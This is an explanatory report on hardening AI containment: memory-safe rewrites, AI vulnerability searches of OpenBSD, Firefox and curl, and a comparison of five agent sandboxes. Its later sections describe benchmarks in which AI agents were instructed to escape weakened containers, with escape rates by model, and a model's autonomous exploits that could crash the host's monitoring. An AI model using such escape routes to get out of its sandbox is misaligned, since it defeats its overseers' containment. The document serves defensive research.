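Google's engineers write a growing share of new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Such flaws made up more than 70% of all Android vulnerabilities in each year from 2019 to 2021. In 2025 their share fell below 20% for the first time, according to figures Google (2025) published about two months before the end of that year.

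Google also found that its Rust code had about a thousandth of the memory-safety vulnerability density of its C and C++ code. A reader's comment in *Rust in Android*, a discussion thread started by the user abraham, restates the underlying figures. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines. The C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million, or one per thousand lines, which is close to the rate for new code in OpenSSL. Google caught the Rust flaw before release, according to Privacy Guides' *Rust in Android*.

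Chance alone can't explain a gap this wide, even though the Rust rate is based on a single flaw. If the true average for five million lines of Rust were above about 5.6 flaws, Google would have had less than a 3% chance of finding at most one. Even at 5.6, the density would be 1.1 flaws per million lines, about 900 times lower than for C and C++.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that people have searched Android's C and C++ code for many years, while much of the Rust is recent. In the cryptographic libraries, the typical vulnerability was open to attack for about four years before developers released a fix. Flaws may still turn up in Android's Rust code, particularly now that AI agents are looking for them. The two bodies of code also do different jobs, and Google's engineers chose which jobs to do in Rust. Accounting for these problems could shrink the gap a good deal but seems unlikely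 to close it.

The figures also cover only one kind of flaw. More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were of other kinds, which could include access-control mistakes that Rust does little to prevent. If the proportions in the cryptographic libraries held elsewhere, changing language would remove at most 37% of vulnerabilities, slightly less than BoringSSL's developers removed by deleting two-thirds of their code.

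Changing language, though, reduces memory errors more than any realistic amount of deletion. At Google's rates, 100,000 lines of Rust would average 0.02 memory-safety flaws, and 100,000 lines of C would average 100. Developers would have to cut the C program to 20 lines to match the Rust program's average.

### What it costs to keep a fork

Deleting code made the forks less compatible with existing programs. OpenSSL is large mainly because its developers maintain old ciphers and protocols that some programs still need. LibreSSL's developers kept more of the library so that existing programs could switch to it, while Google deleted code more freely from its fork, BoringSSL, and advises outsiders against using it. Google could do this because it knew which programs would use BoringSSL and could change them. A company that writes software for its own containment stack is in much the same position,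 as long as it doesn't depend on many other people's programs.

Forking also creates ongoing work. LibreSSL's developers inherited 44 vulnerabilities and had to deal with them in their own copy, even where OpenSSL's developers had already written a fix. BoringSSL's developers check whether each new OpenSSL advisory applies to their library. In January 2026 they found that BoringSSL still shared a data structure involved in several of the new flaws, so they checked every place their library used it and found no errors.

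Blessing and colleagues measured all three libraries from 2014 to 2020 and found that each gradually grew. By the end, LibreSSL, which was meant to be minimal and secure, was roughly the size OpenSSL had been at the time of Heartbleed. Its developers had added about as much code as they had deleted. If the new code was no better than the old, most of the benefit of the deletions was gone.

### Rewriting programs with AI

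Changing a program's language used to take even more work than forking it, because somebody had to rewrite the whole program. Google mostly avoided rewrites by using Rust for new code. In 2026 two teams showed that AI agents could rewrite a large existing program in months or even days.

The first was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends on. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought the project in 2025. In May 2026, Sumner used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, to Rust. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the Rust version, and at least two others saw only the changes and had to look for reasons they were wrong. The job took 11 days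 and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Bun's source code grew from 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, to about 780,000 lines of Rust. Some of that growth may be comments, because Sumner doesn't say whether the second figure includes them. The program that users download shrank by about 20% on Linux and Windows, but a good part of that came from separate work on how the team packages it. On Linux, the translation itself saved 6.8 of the original 88 megabytes. The smaller file doesn't mean a smaller attack surface, since the new Bun was supposed to do everything the old one did.

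The translation introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then broke. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the old code did necessary work inside a check. Rust leaves checks of that type out of finished programs, so the work no longer happened. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

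Another regression shows the benefit of changing languages. The agents had copied an old counting error that could make Bun write past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, the team had built the Zig version without automatic checks for this, so the error could have corrupted memory. The Rust version stopped with an error instead, and although a crash is still a bug, it is far less useful to an attacker.

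Bun is still not free of memory errors. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to make sure the code follows some of the rules that Rust normally enforces. Most of these blocks are single lines that interact with C or C++ libraries. Bun still includes many such libraries, including BoringSSL. During the rewrite, a reviewing agent caught Rust code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice when interacting with a C library.

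GitHub's project had different aims. Its Copilot agent runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led a rewrite of the runtime from TypeScript to Rust and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three and a half months and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, and that model use cost $120,000. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that AI agents replaced one component at a time, in 128 separate changes, and the team kept releasing new versions throughout.

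TypeScript is already memory-safe, so GitHub had less to gain from Rust's memory safety than Bun did. The team wanted speed and a runtime that other programs could include directly. But TypeScript programs need a JavaScript engine, in this case V8, a huge C++ program with a long history of vulnerabilities. Removing V8 could shrink the trusted computing base considerably, even if GitHub's own code grew. The Rust version has more than 800,000 lines, but it is unclear whether that is more or less than the TypeScript it replaced.

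Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that nobody at GitHub read all of those lines. The same must be true of Bun, where Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on the reviewing agents and the tests. Both projects had extensive tests. Bun's make about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Tests like these can confirm that the new program does what the old one did, but they are much worse at showing that it does nothing else, which is what matters in a sandbox. Engineer's Codex adds that agents tend to miss behaviour of the old program that nobody has written down or tested. Since the merge, Bun's team has put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed what they found.

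AI has made rewriting code much cheaper. Bun's rewrite cost about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, translating the 89,000 lines that BoringSSL kept in 2014 would cost less than $30,000, although code that protects encryption keys would need more checking than Bun did. Maintaining a fork should also become cheaper, because an agent can read an advisory and look for the same flaw in another copy of the code.

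AI also makes it easier to add code. While agents were translating the Copilot runtime, the rest of the team "continued to greatly expand the runtime's capabilities and reach", according to Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026). If agents can add features as easily as they translate them, a program could regain its old size much faster than LibreSSL did. Neither team was trying to remove features, and the tests that made the rewrites possible would have failed if an agent had dropped one. To make the programs smaller, the developers would first have had to decide which features their users could do without. Google could make that decision for BoringSSL because it was the main user.

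## OpenBSD and other hardened software searched by AI

OpenBSD is a free operating system, often used for firewalls, whose developers are known for putting security first. People have spent decades cleaning its code, so searching it can show what a thorough AI search finds in such code, which the comparison of OpenSSL with its forks could not. AI agents searched OpenBSD, Firefox and curl in 2026, and the maintainers of all three have published some of the results.

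### Thirty years of auditing

OpenBSD's developers have audited their code since the summer of 1996. They check every critical component file by file for ordinary bugs, because some later turn out to be security flaws. When they discover a new type of mistake, they often recheck code they have already audited. OSNews (2006) described the system as "clean, comprehensible, and correct from the ground up". The developers also delete code, most visibly in LibreSSL, their fork of OpenSSL.

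OpenBSD (2026) still claimed "only two remote holes in the default install" in more than thirty years when it released version 7.9 in May. As the critical website isopenbsdsecu.re points out, this counts only flaws that let a stranger run code on the machine over a network. It leaves out crashes, flaws that give extra rights to someone who already has an account, and flaws in software outside the default installation. According to the site, other operating systems have also had few flaws of the kind OpenBSD counts.

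### A thousand runs for under $20,000

Carlini and colleagues ran agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times using Claude Mythos Preview, for less than $20,000 in total. The agents reported several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code for TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, which let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP. The flaw was in a feature that the developers added in 1998 to speed up recovery from lost data. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

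OpenBSD's developers published a fix on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. They wrote only that certain invalid packets "could crash the kernel" (OpenBSD, 2026). According to Plura's *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German news site heise, the fix took three lines and the developers labelled it a reliability fix, not a security fix. Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice. That may be true of accidental crashes, but an attacker could send the invalid packets deliberately.

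The worst finding in OpenBSD was a crash, so the search apparently found no way to take over a machine running it. Using the same method on FreeBSD, a related system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server after several hours of scanning and wrote a working exploit for it without human help. The exploit gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine. Several protections that would normally have hindered the exploit happened not to cover that code.

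The Linux kernel also withstood remote takeover despite being very large, so OpenBSD's better result may not be due to its simplicity. Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them in several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's defence in depth. The model did succeed when the attacker already had access to the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit, typically one that gave an ordinary user full control.

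For a containment stack, attacks from inside matter more than attacks from the internet. An agent's code in a container already runs on the host, so it is closer to a local user than to a remote attacker. OpenBSD's count of remote holes therefore doesn't show how well the system would resist attacks from inside.

### OpenBSD's patches since then

OpenBSD released 36 patches for version 7.7 in about a year and 54 for version 7.9 in six months, three times as many per month. The patches include one for a flaw that let a local user gain full control and another for a kernel memory error that attackers could trigger remotely on some machines with a particular encryption setting.

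The patch list doesn't record who found the flaws or how, so the share found by AI is unknown. The number of patches is also a poor measure of the number of flaws, since some patches fix only reliability problems, while a single September patch for Unbound, a program that looks up internet addresses, covered 35 numbered vulnerabilities. Between mid-September and mid-November, seven patches covered 89 numbered vulnerabilities in software that OpenBSD's developers take from other projects: Unbound, a second address-lookup program and the graphical system. The developers' own auditing can't fully make up for the amount of outside code they include.

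### A flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a production virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. A malicious guest could use the flaw to write to parts of the host program's memory that it should not have been able to reach. Carlini and colleagues did not name the monitor because the flaw was still unpatched when they published in April.

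Some of a monitor's code has to bypass the language's safety rules, for example to handle the guest's memory. When a virtual machine starts, its monitor sets aside a block of the host's memory to act as the guest's memory. The guest may later ask its simulated disk to put data at a particular address. The monitor then has to translate that address into a host address and write the data there.

Rust's compiler can ensure that ordinary operations stay within bounds, but it cannot check every use of raw addresses supplied at run time. The programmer therefore has to put the risky step in an unsafe block, like those in Bun. Java and Python programs can also work with raw memory.

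The flaw was in one of these unprotected operations, though Carlini and colleagues have not said which. The flaw doesn't contradict Google's finding of very few memory errors in Android's Rust code, since a monitor does an unusual amount of work close to the hardware. Because unsafe blocks are marked, reviewers can also concentrate on them. A monitor with fewer simulated devices should need fewer unsafe blocks.

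An attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit that did more than that, although Carlini and colleagues think the flaw could form part of a longer attack. A crash would not free an agent or give it the model weights, but it would stop everything running on that host, including any monitoring software.

### Firefox after two models

Mozilla's searches of Firefox led to 22 security fixes with Opus 4.6 and then 271 with Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla's engineers base the rating on the type of crash and generally don't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Most high-severity flaws would not compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser runs web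 pages in a sandbox.

False alarms were a small problem in these searches. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla from the Opus 4.6 search were real. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, and found that they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The newer agents have to produce a test that triggers the suspected bug, which exposes most mistakes.

The rise from 22 to 271 suggests that a stronger model finds many flaws that a weaker one missed, but between the two searches Mozilla's engineers also built their own search system and improved their instructions to the agents. They also searched harder with older methods such as fuzzing, which found about 37 of the 423 security bugs fixed in April, more than the monthly average from all methods in 2025. The engineers say they have not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

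### Successive searches of curl

curl is much smaller than Firefox, at 176,000 lines of C. Its developers had already run fuzzers on it for years. Three AI tools had then led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including a dozen or so published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Daniel Stenberg is curl's lead developer.

In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to search curl for vulnerabilities on behalf of Stenberg's team. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the team accepted only one. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing. He also thought new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find because earlier tools had found the easy ones, but he warned that the search was not over.

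The warning was right. AISLE, the company that searched OpenSSL, says Stenberg's post prompted a wave of research that led to a record 18 numbered vulnerabilities in one release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) then announced 22 for the October release. By November, the year's total was 81, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

Some of these flaws were already in curl in May. The Mythos Preview report had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes one, reported by a researcher in August, that was in every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0. Curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes another that affected versions up to 8.20.0, the latest at the time of the search. Both were low-severity flaws in features that few people use.

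In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner service found a more serious memory error in curl. In rare conditions, a malicious server could exploit the error to run code on the computer of someone uploading data, though Stenberg thinks a crash would be much more likely. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. The service searched curl again in November, after the project had enrolled, and found nothing that the team rated above low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

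| Verdict of curl's team | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |

Most of the November reports described real bugs that the team did not think could harm anyone, and few were wrong about the code. By then the team had also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Judgements of severity also vary. When Anthropic's contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports on various programs, they agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89% of them, but curl's maintainers were much harder to convince.

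Real vulnerability reports have become a heavier burden than false ones for curl's maintainers. Worthless AI-written reports were so common in 2025 that the maintainers ended their reward programme in February 2026. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that this problem had gone by April. In a later post, quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. Since late October they have handled minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders can help. They don't expect the number of reports to fall for several months.

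### Whether the flaws run out

In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". An elite human researcher could have found every bug Mozilla had seen. Stenberg likewise says that AI tools have found new examples of familiar mistakes in curl, but no new kinds of mistake. If that continues, a program has a limited number of flaws, each fix leaves fewer to find, and the developers of a small program should finish sooner.

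The opposing view is that each new model will find flaws that earlier ones missed, so nobody can tell when a program has none left. A fall in the number of flaws found is weak evidence that none remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a model can recognise only 64 of them. If each search finds half of the recognisable flaws that remain, four searches will find 32, 16, 8 and 4. The program will look nearly free of flaws, but it will still have 40. A stronger model that finds half of all the remaining flaws would find 20 in its first search.

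curl's history fits this pattern, with one confirmed flaw in May and dozens in the months that followed. But the later flaws did not all need a stronger model, because many more people were searching, with different tools and instructions. OpenBSD's program isakmpd, which sets up encrypted connections between networks, is a similar case. In early October OpenBSD's developers fixed "numerous bugs" in it. They had to release further fixes on 20 October and 5 November for flaws that let outsiders crash it.

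Developers also add new flaws. curl's team makes about 11 changes a day. If developers add *r* flaws between searches, and each search finds a share *p* of all the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at

*r* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If developers add 10 flaws between searches, a search that finds half of the flaws present will leave 10 each time, however often they repeat it. A search that finds 90% will leave about one. The number can reach zero only if the search finds every flaw or the developers stop adding them.

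This supports the case for small software for a reason other than line count. A component with one fixed job may need few changes, so each search would make lasting progress, and its developers could afford to search all of it again with every new model. curl is a poor test of this because it supports more than two dozen protocols and its developers keep extending it. Its record does show that 176,000 lines of well-tested C were too many for the AI searches of 2026 to find every flaw in. Stenberg judges that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 flaws.

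The severity of the flaws gives the optimists a little more support. The worst of several dozen findings in OpenBSD was a crash, and most of curl's confirmed flaws were minor. Long auditing may remove dangerous flaws before trivial ones. But curl's high-severity flaw was found only in September, after thirty years of work on the code, so a run of minor findings does not guarantee that the next will be minor.

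### Delays and barriers

Some protections work only by making an attack laborious. A person may give up on an exploit that takes weeks of tedious work, but many copies of a model can do the same work quickly. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect protections that rely on this "friction" to become much weaker, while "hard barriers" remain useful.

They give two examples of hard barriers. W^X ("write or execute") prevents a piece of memory from being both writable and executable at the same time, so an attacker cannot simply write new instructions there and run them. Address randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. OpenBSD's developers adopted both early and were the first to turn on randomisation by default in a widely used operating system. However, Mythos Preview repeatedly got past the Linux kernel's version of randomisation by using a second flaw to learn where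 things were. Randomisation is a less clear example of a hard barrier than W^X because it works only while attackers have no such flaw.

Firefox is a clearer example. Security researchers had escaped its sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects in the browser's main process. Mozilla's engineers made these objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each flaw separately. Logs of the later AI searches record many attempts at the same kind of escape, all of which failed because of this change.

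Cutting a program from 50 flaws to 25 mostly slows attackers, while removing a whole function blocks any attack that depends on it, however patient the attacker. The curl flaw that a researcher reported in August affected only programs that used HTTP/2 server push, a feature that curl's developers already planned to remove. They also plan to drop support for NTLM and SMB, two old Microsoft networking technologies.

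When OpenBSD's developers repaired isakmpd in October, they removed some debugging and logging features so that they could confine the program with two of OpenBSD's own tools, pledge and unveil. Pledge limits what a program may ask the operating system to do, and unveil limits which files it can see. The developers wrote in the patch notes that the confinement is there to limit the damage from "undiscovered bugs".

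## Five AI sandboxes compared: how much of the host each one exposes

A sandbox serves the same purpose as pledge and unveil, but it confines everything an AI agent runs. It works only if its own code and settings are secure, so designers try to limit how much of the host the agent's code can reach. Direct comparisons of sandbox designs are rare, but *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products measured on the same computer.

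### Where each design handles a system call

To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has more than 400 kinds of system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles them.

In a container, the host's kernel handles the agent's system calls. A program such as runc sets up the container's separate view of files, processes and the network, so the agent's confinement depends on that program and its settings as well as on the host kernel.

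gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel in between. Its largest component, the Sentry, receives the program's system calls and also manages its memory and threads, according to gVisor's documentation. Programmers call this a user-space kernel because it runs as an ordinary process outside the host's kernel. The developers wrote it in Go for memory safety, according to Google Cloud. The Sentry still needs the host kernel for some of its work, but a filter restricts which system calls it can make. An attacker would normally have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open.

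In a microVM, the guest's own kernel, usually a full Linux kernel, handles system calls. An attacker who takes over the guest still needs a flaw in the monitor or in the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines to reach the host. Some monitors also have a filter that limits what an attacker can do after taking them over.

The host kernel is part of the trusted computing base in all three designs. gVisor and microVMs reduce the attack surface, because the agent's code can reach much less of the host kernel. They don't make the trusted computing base smaller, and they add a good deal of code of their own.

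### What the five products expose

Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox run code in microVMs. Their monitors are Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and libkrun, respectively, all written in Rust. Daytona runs code in containers with runc, and the fifth product is gVisor itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested each product with its default settings. They recorded which system calls its host program made while the sandbox ran a data analysis script, and which calls its filter would have allowed. They also checked how many of 14 risky kernel functions the code in the sandbox could reach.

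| Product | Design | Kinds of system call observed | Kinds the filter allows | Risky functions reachable (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| E2B (Firecracker) | microVM | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | microVM | 25 | no filter | 11 |
| Daytona (runc) | container | 62 | no filter | 11 |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | microVM | 8 | filtered, number unknown | 12 |

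In normal use, the microVM monitors made the fewest kinds of call because the guest's kernel handled most requests. But an attacker who had taken over the host program could make any call that the filter allows. E2B's filter allows 55 kinds, while microsandbox allows all of them, although its monitor normally uses only 25.

Past attackers have used each of the 14 functions in the last column, or something closely related, to break out of a container or gain full control of a machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov rank all five products by how many of these functions their test reached, but the counts aren't directly comparable. The test ran inside the sandbox, so in a microVM it reached functions in the guest's kernel, and exploiting one would usually give the attacker only the guest. In Daytona it reached functions in the host's kernel, so Daytona's 11 is more worrying than Arrakis's 12.

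The comparison between the three microVM products is fairer, and they range from 7 to 12. Arrakis does worst, partly because its default setup lets code in the guest start its own virtual machines, which exposes more of the host's virtualisation code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not tell whether Arrakis's developers intended this.

Daytona's results reflect its developers' choices as well as its design. Daytona starts every container in "privileged" mode, which switches off Docker's usual filter and several other protections. The researchers looked for seven standard Linux protections, and an operator can't add five of them without changing Daytona's source code. Docker's usual filter would have helped, but much less than Firecracker's, because a 2026 version of Docker's filter allowed 361 kinds of system call unconditionally.

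Andronchik and Lokhmakov also ran 28 checks for information about the host that code in the sandbox could read. They found none in E2B or microsandbox, one item in Arrakis, two in gVisor and ten in Daytona, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. Such details can help an attacker choose an exploit, but they don't by themselves let an agent escape the sandbox.

### Old versions and empty records

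In the two years to May 2026, runc had four recorded vulnerabilities, all of which allowed some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and three of those four were at least potential escapes. Over the same period, the Linux kernel had about 3,500. A container lets the agent's code directly reach many of the kernel's flaws, so how much of the kernel a sandbox exposes probably matters more than the few flaws in the sandbox programs.

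Firecracker has the strictest known filter of the five, yet both of its recorded flaws were escape flaws. The filter limits what an attacker can do with a compromised monitor, but it doesn't prevent bugs in the monitor's code.

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers released recent fixes 165 to 458 days before the flaws became public. How soon users got the fixes depended on whoever packaged these programs into products.

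| Product | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| gVisor | up to date, because users install it directly |
| Daytona | up to date, through regular Docker releases |
| microsandbox | updated every one to three months |
| E2B, on the customer's own servers | same version of Firecracker for 399 days |
| Arrakis | same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days |

The last two figures are the time since each product's developers last changed the version, so users had gone without any particular fix for less time than that. Arrakis was 12 Cloud Hypervisor releases behind, including one that had fixed a serious flaw about three months earlier. E2B's default version of Firecracker lacked a six-week-old fix for a serious flaw. The version E2B uses in its own cloud service is not public.

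So the product with the weakest design was up to date, while two with stronger designs were not. A small monitor has fewer flaws to patch, but a known flaw remains until someone installs the fix. Regardless of its size, gVisor has an advantage in patching because no second team has to adopt each release.

libkrun has no recorded vulnerabilities at all, in about 72,000 lines of code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking of recorded flaws because they found no published study of it and no sign that its developers fuzz it. Chance alone could also explain the clean record. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines and had two recorded flaws in two years. At the same rate libkrun would have had 1.7 on average, and the probability of none would be e^(−1.7), or about 18%. Probably fewer people have searched it, too, since about 2,100 users have starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub,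 compared with 34,200 for Firecracker.

Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the programs compiled and did not run them. One of the 18 covered the simulated disk, where an outside reviewer found a potential sandbox escape by hand in 2026. Of the five sandbox programs, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing and a public page of results. Amazon, which develops Firecracker, may well fuzz it privately.

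### Models against deliberately weak containers

Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to escape from any of the products. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to escape, but only from containers. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

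The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench has 18 scenarios. In each, the agent has a command line in a container with one deliberate, publicly known weakness. The agent is told to escape but not what the weakness is, and it succeeds if it reads a secret file outside the container. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still cut off from real systems.

A security expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5. Some scenarios rely on a misconfiguration and others on a flaw in code. The last column of the table gives the share of attempts in which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped. These were the best of the nine models first tested.

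| Difficulty | Misconfigurations | Code flaws | Estimated time for an expert | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | under 10 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 to 30 minutes | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% |

The figures for levels 1 and 2 follow from the overall success rates, 50% for GPT-5 and 49% for Opus 4.5. Each model made 90 attempts, five at each scenario. About 44 succeeded, including 14 at level 3 and none above it, so nearly all of the 30 attempts at levels 1 and 2 must have succeeded.

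Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 16%. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. It gave up early in 92% of its failures, so its score is weak evidence of how well the containers would hold against a more persistent model.

Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each doubling of the budget raised the average success rate across scenarios by about the same number of percentage points, but a single scenario could go from no successes to many at a particular budget. A container that withstands a short test may therefore fail a longer one.

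Many attempts cost only about $1, so an attacker can also try again. If each attempt at a scenario has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%.

Marchand and colleagues later added newer models and raised the budget to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in all 18 scenarios. The researchers compare this with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5 (49% elsewhere in the paper), but that rate is per attempt and comes from runs with one-fortieth of the budget. Mythos Preview's per-attempt rate was 84% (76 of 90). Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds of attempts. Even allowing for the larger budget, the newer models solved scenarios at levels where the earlier ones had never succeeded.

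Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit in all 14 of its failures. The other three models did so in 47% to 65% of theirs. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would end the agent's run and attract attention in a real deployment. But because all of Mythos Preview's failures involved crashes, they are poor evidence that any container resisted it.

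### Misconfigurations and flaws in code

The benchmark does not measure how often these models would escape from an up-to-date, correctly configured container. All ten code flaws, including the runc flaw that Rashidi confirmed, date from 2016 to 2024 and have fixes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary written before the newer models were added, reports that every successful escape used a weakness that was already public.

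The other eight scenarios involve misconfigurations, which no update would fix. In one, someone has let the container send commands to the Docker service on its host. Every program involved works as its developers intended. Deleting code elsewhere in the system wouldn't help, and neither would a proof that Docker meets its specification, because the specification allows this access.

Simplification can still help with misconfigurations by removing options. If a sandbox has no privileged mode, nobody can switch it on by mistake. The risk is that a sandbox's developers make the wrong choice for everyone, as Daytona's did by always using privileged mode.

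The risk from a code flaw depends on whether the agent can reach the faulty function and what it would gain by exploiting it. Five of the ten code flaws are in the Linux kernel, and exploiting one of these inside a microVM would normally give the agent control of only the guest. Marchand and colleagues relied on this when they put their containers inside virtual machines. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and to add a container inside it.

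Specialists make both kinds of mistake. While building the benchmark, the researchers found that models escaped in four unplanned ways. In two, the models used default login details on the surrounding virtual machine, and in the other two they used other old flaws in the same kernels. The researchers changed the login settings and blocked one of the kernel routes by leaving a whole feature out of that kernel.

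### What stronger isolation costs

Intercepting system calls is one of gVisor's main performance problems, according to Bogomolov's *Releasing Systrap* (2023). How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no overhead when a program uses memory it already has. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that getting new memory is slower, because gVisor has to keep two sets of records of where that memory is. In the same tests, programs in gVisor and in ordinary containers slowed down as more sandboxes ran beside them, but programs in Firecracker did not.

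MicroVMs take longer to start. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports start-up times of 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata Containers (which puts each container in a light virtual machine), and 2.4 for Firecracker. These times are only a rough guide, because the paper promotes a competing product and its Firecracker figure includes extra software for running containers.

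For most agents, these delays are small compared with the time they spend waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. *Airlock* (2026) found that calls to the model took over 70% of the total time in a sandbox based on virtual machines. If a sandbox made everything else 40% slower, the whole task would take at most 12% longer (0.3 × 0.4). Tuning can reduce the slowdown further. At the Chinese company Ant, 70% of applications lost less than 1% of their performance in gVisor and another 25% lost less than 3%, according to gVisor (2021).

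The overhead matters more for very short jobs and very large numbers of sandboxes. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that setting up a container or microVM can be out of proportion for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), 512 containers on one machine needed about 100 gigabytes, or 5% of the machine's memory. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that virtual machines need more memory because each has its own kernel. Overhead can also push developers towards weaker isolation. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), for example, presents a way to train coding agents without containers.

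Compatibility can be a bigger obstacle than speed. gVisor has a low count of risky functions partly because it leaves some out, such as io_uring, a fast way to read and write data. This makes gVisor safer but less useful for programs that need them. It supports fewer programs than Docker, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *Sandlock* mentions problems with build tools, which coding agents use constantly. A post on gVisor's website describes checking tens of thousands of software engineering tasks for such failures. Possible causes include missing system information and small differences in how files behave.

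A microVM avoids most of these problems by running a normal Linux kernel, but it makes some hardware harder to use. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) runs its agents in virtual machines except when they need a graphics processor. Giving a virtual machine access to one was too cumbersome, so that work runs in containers, which provide a weaker boundary.

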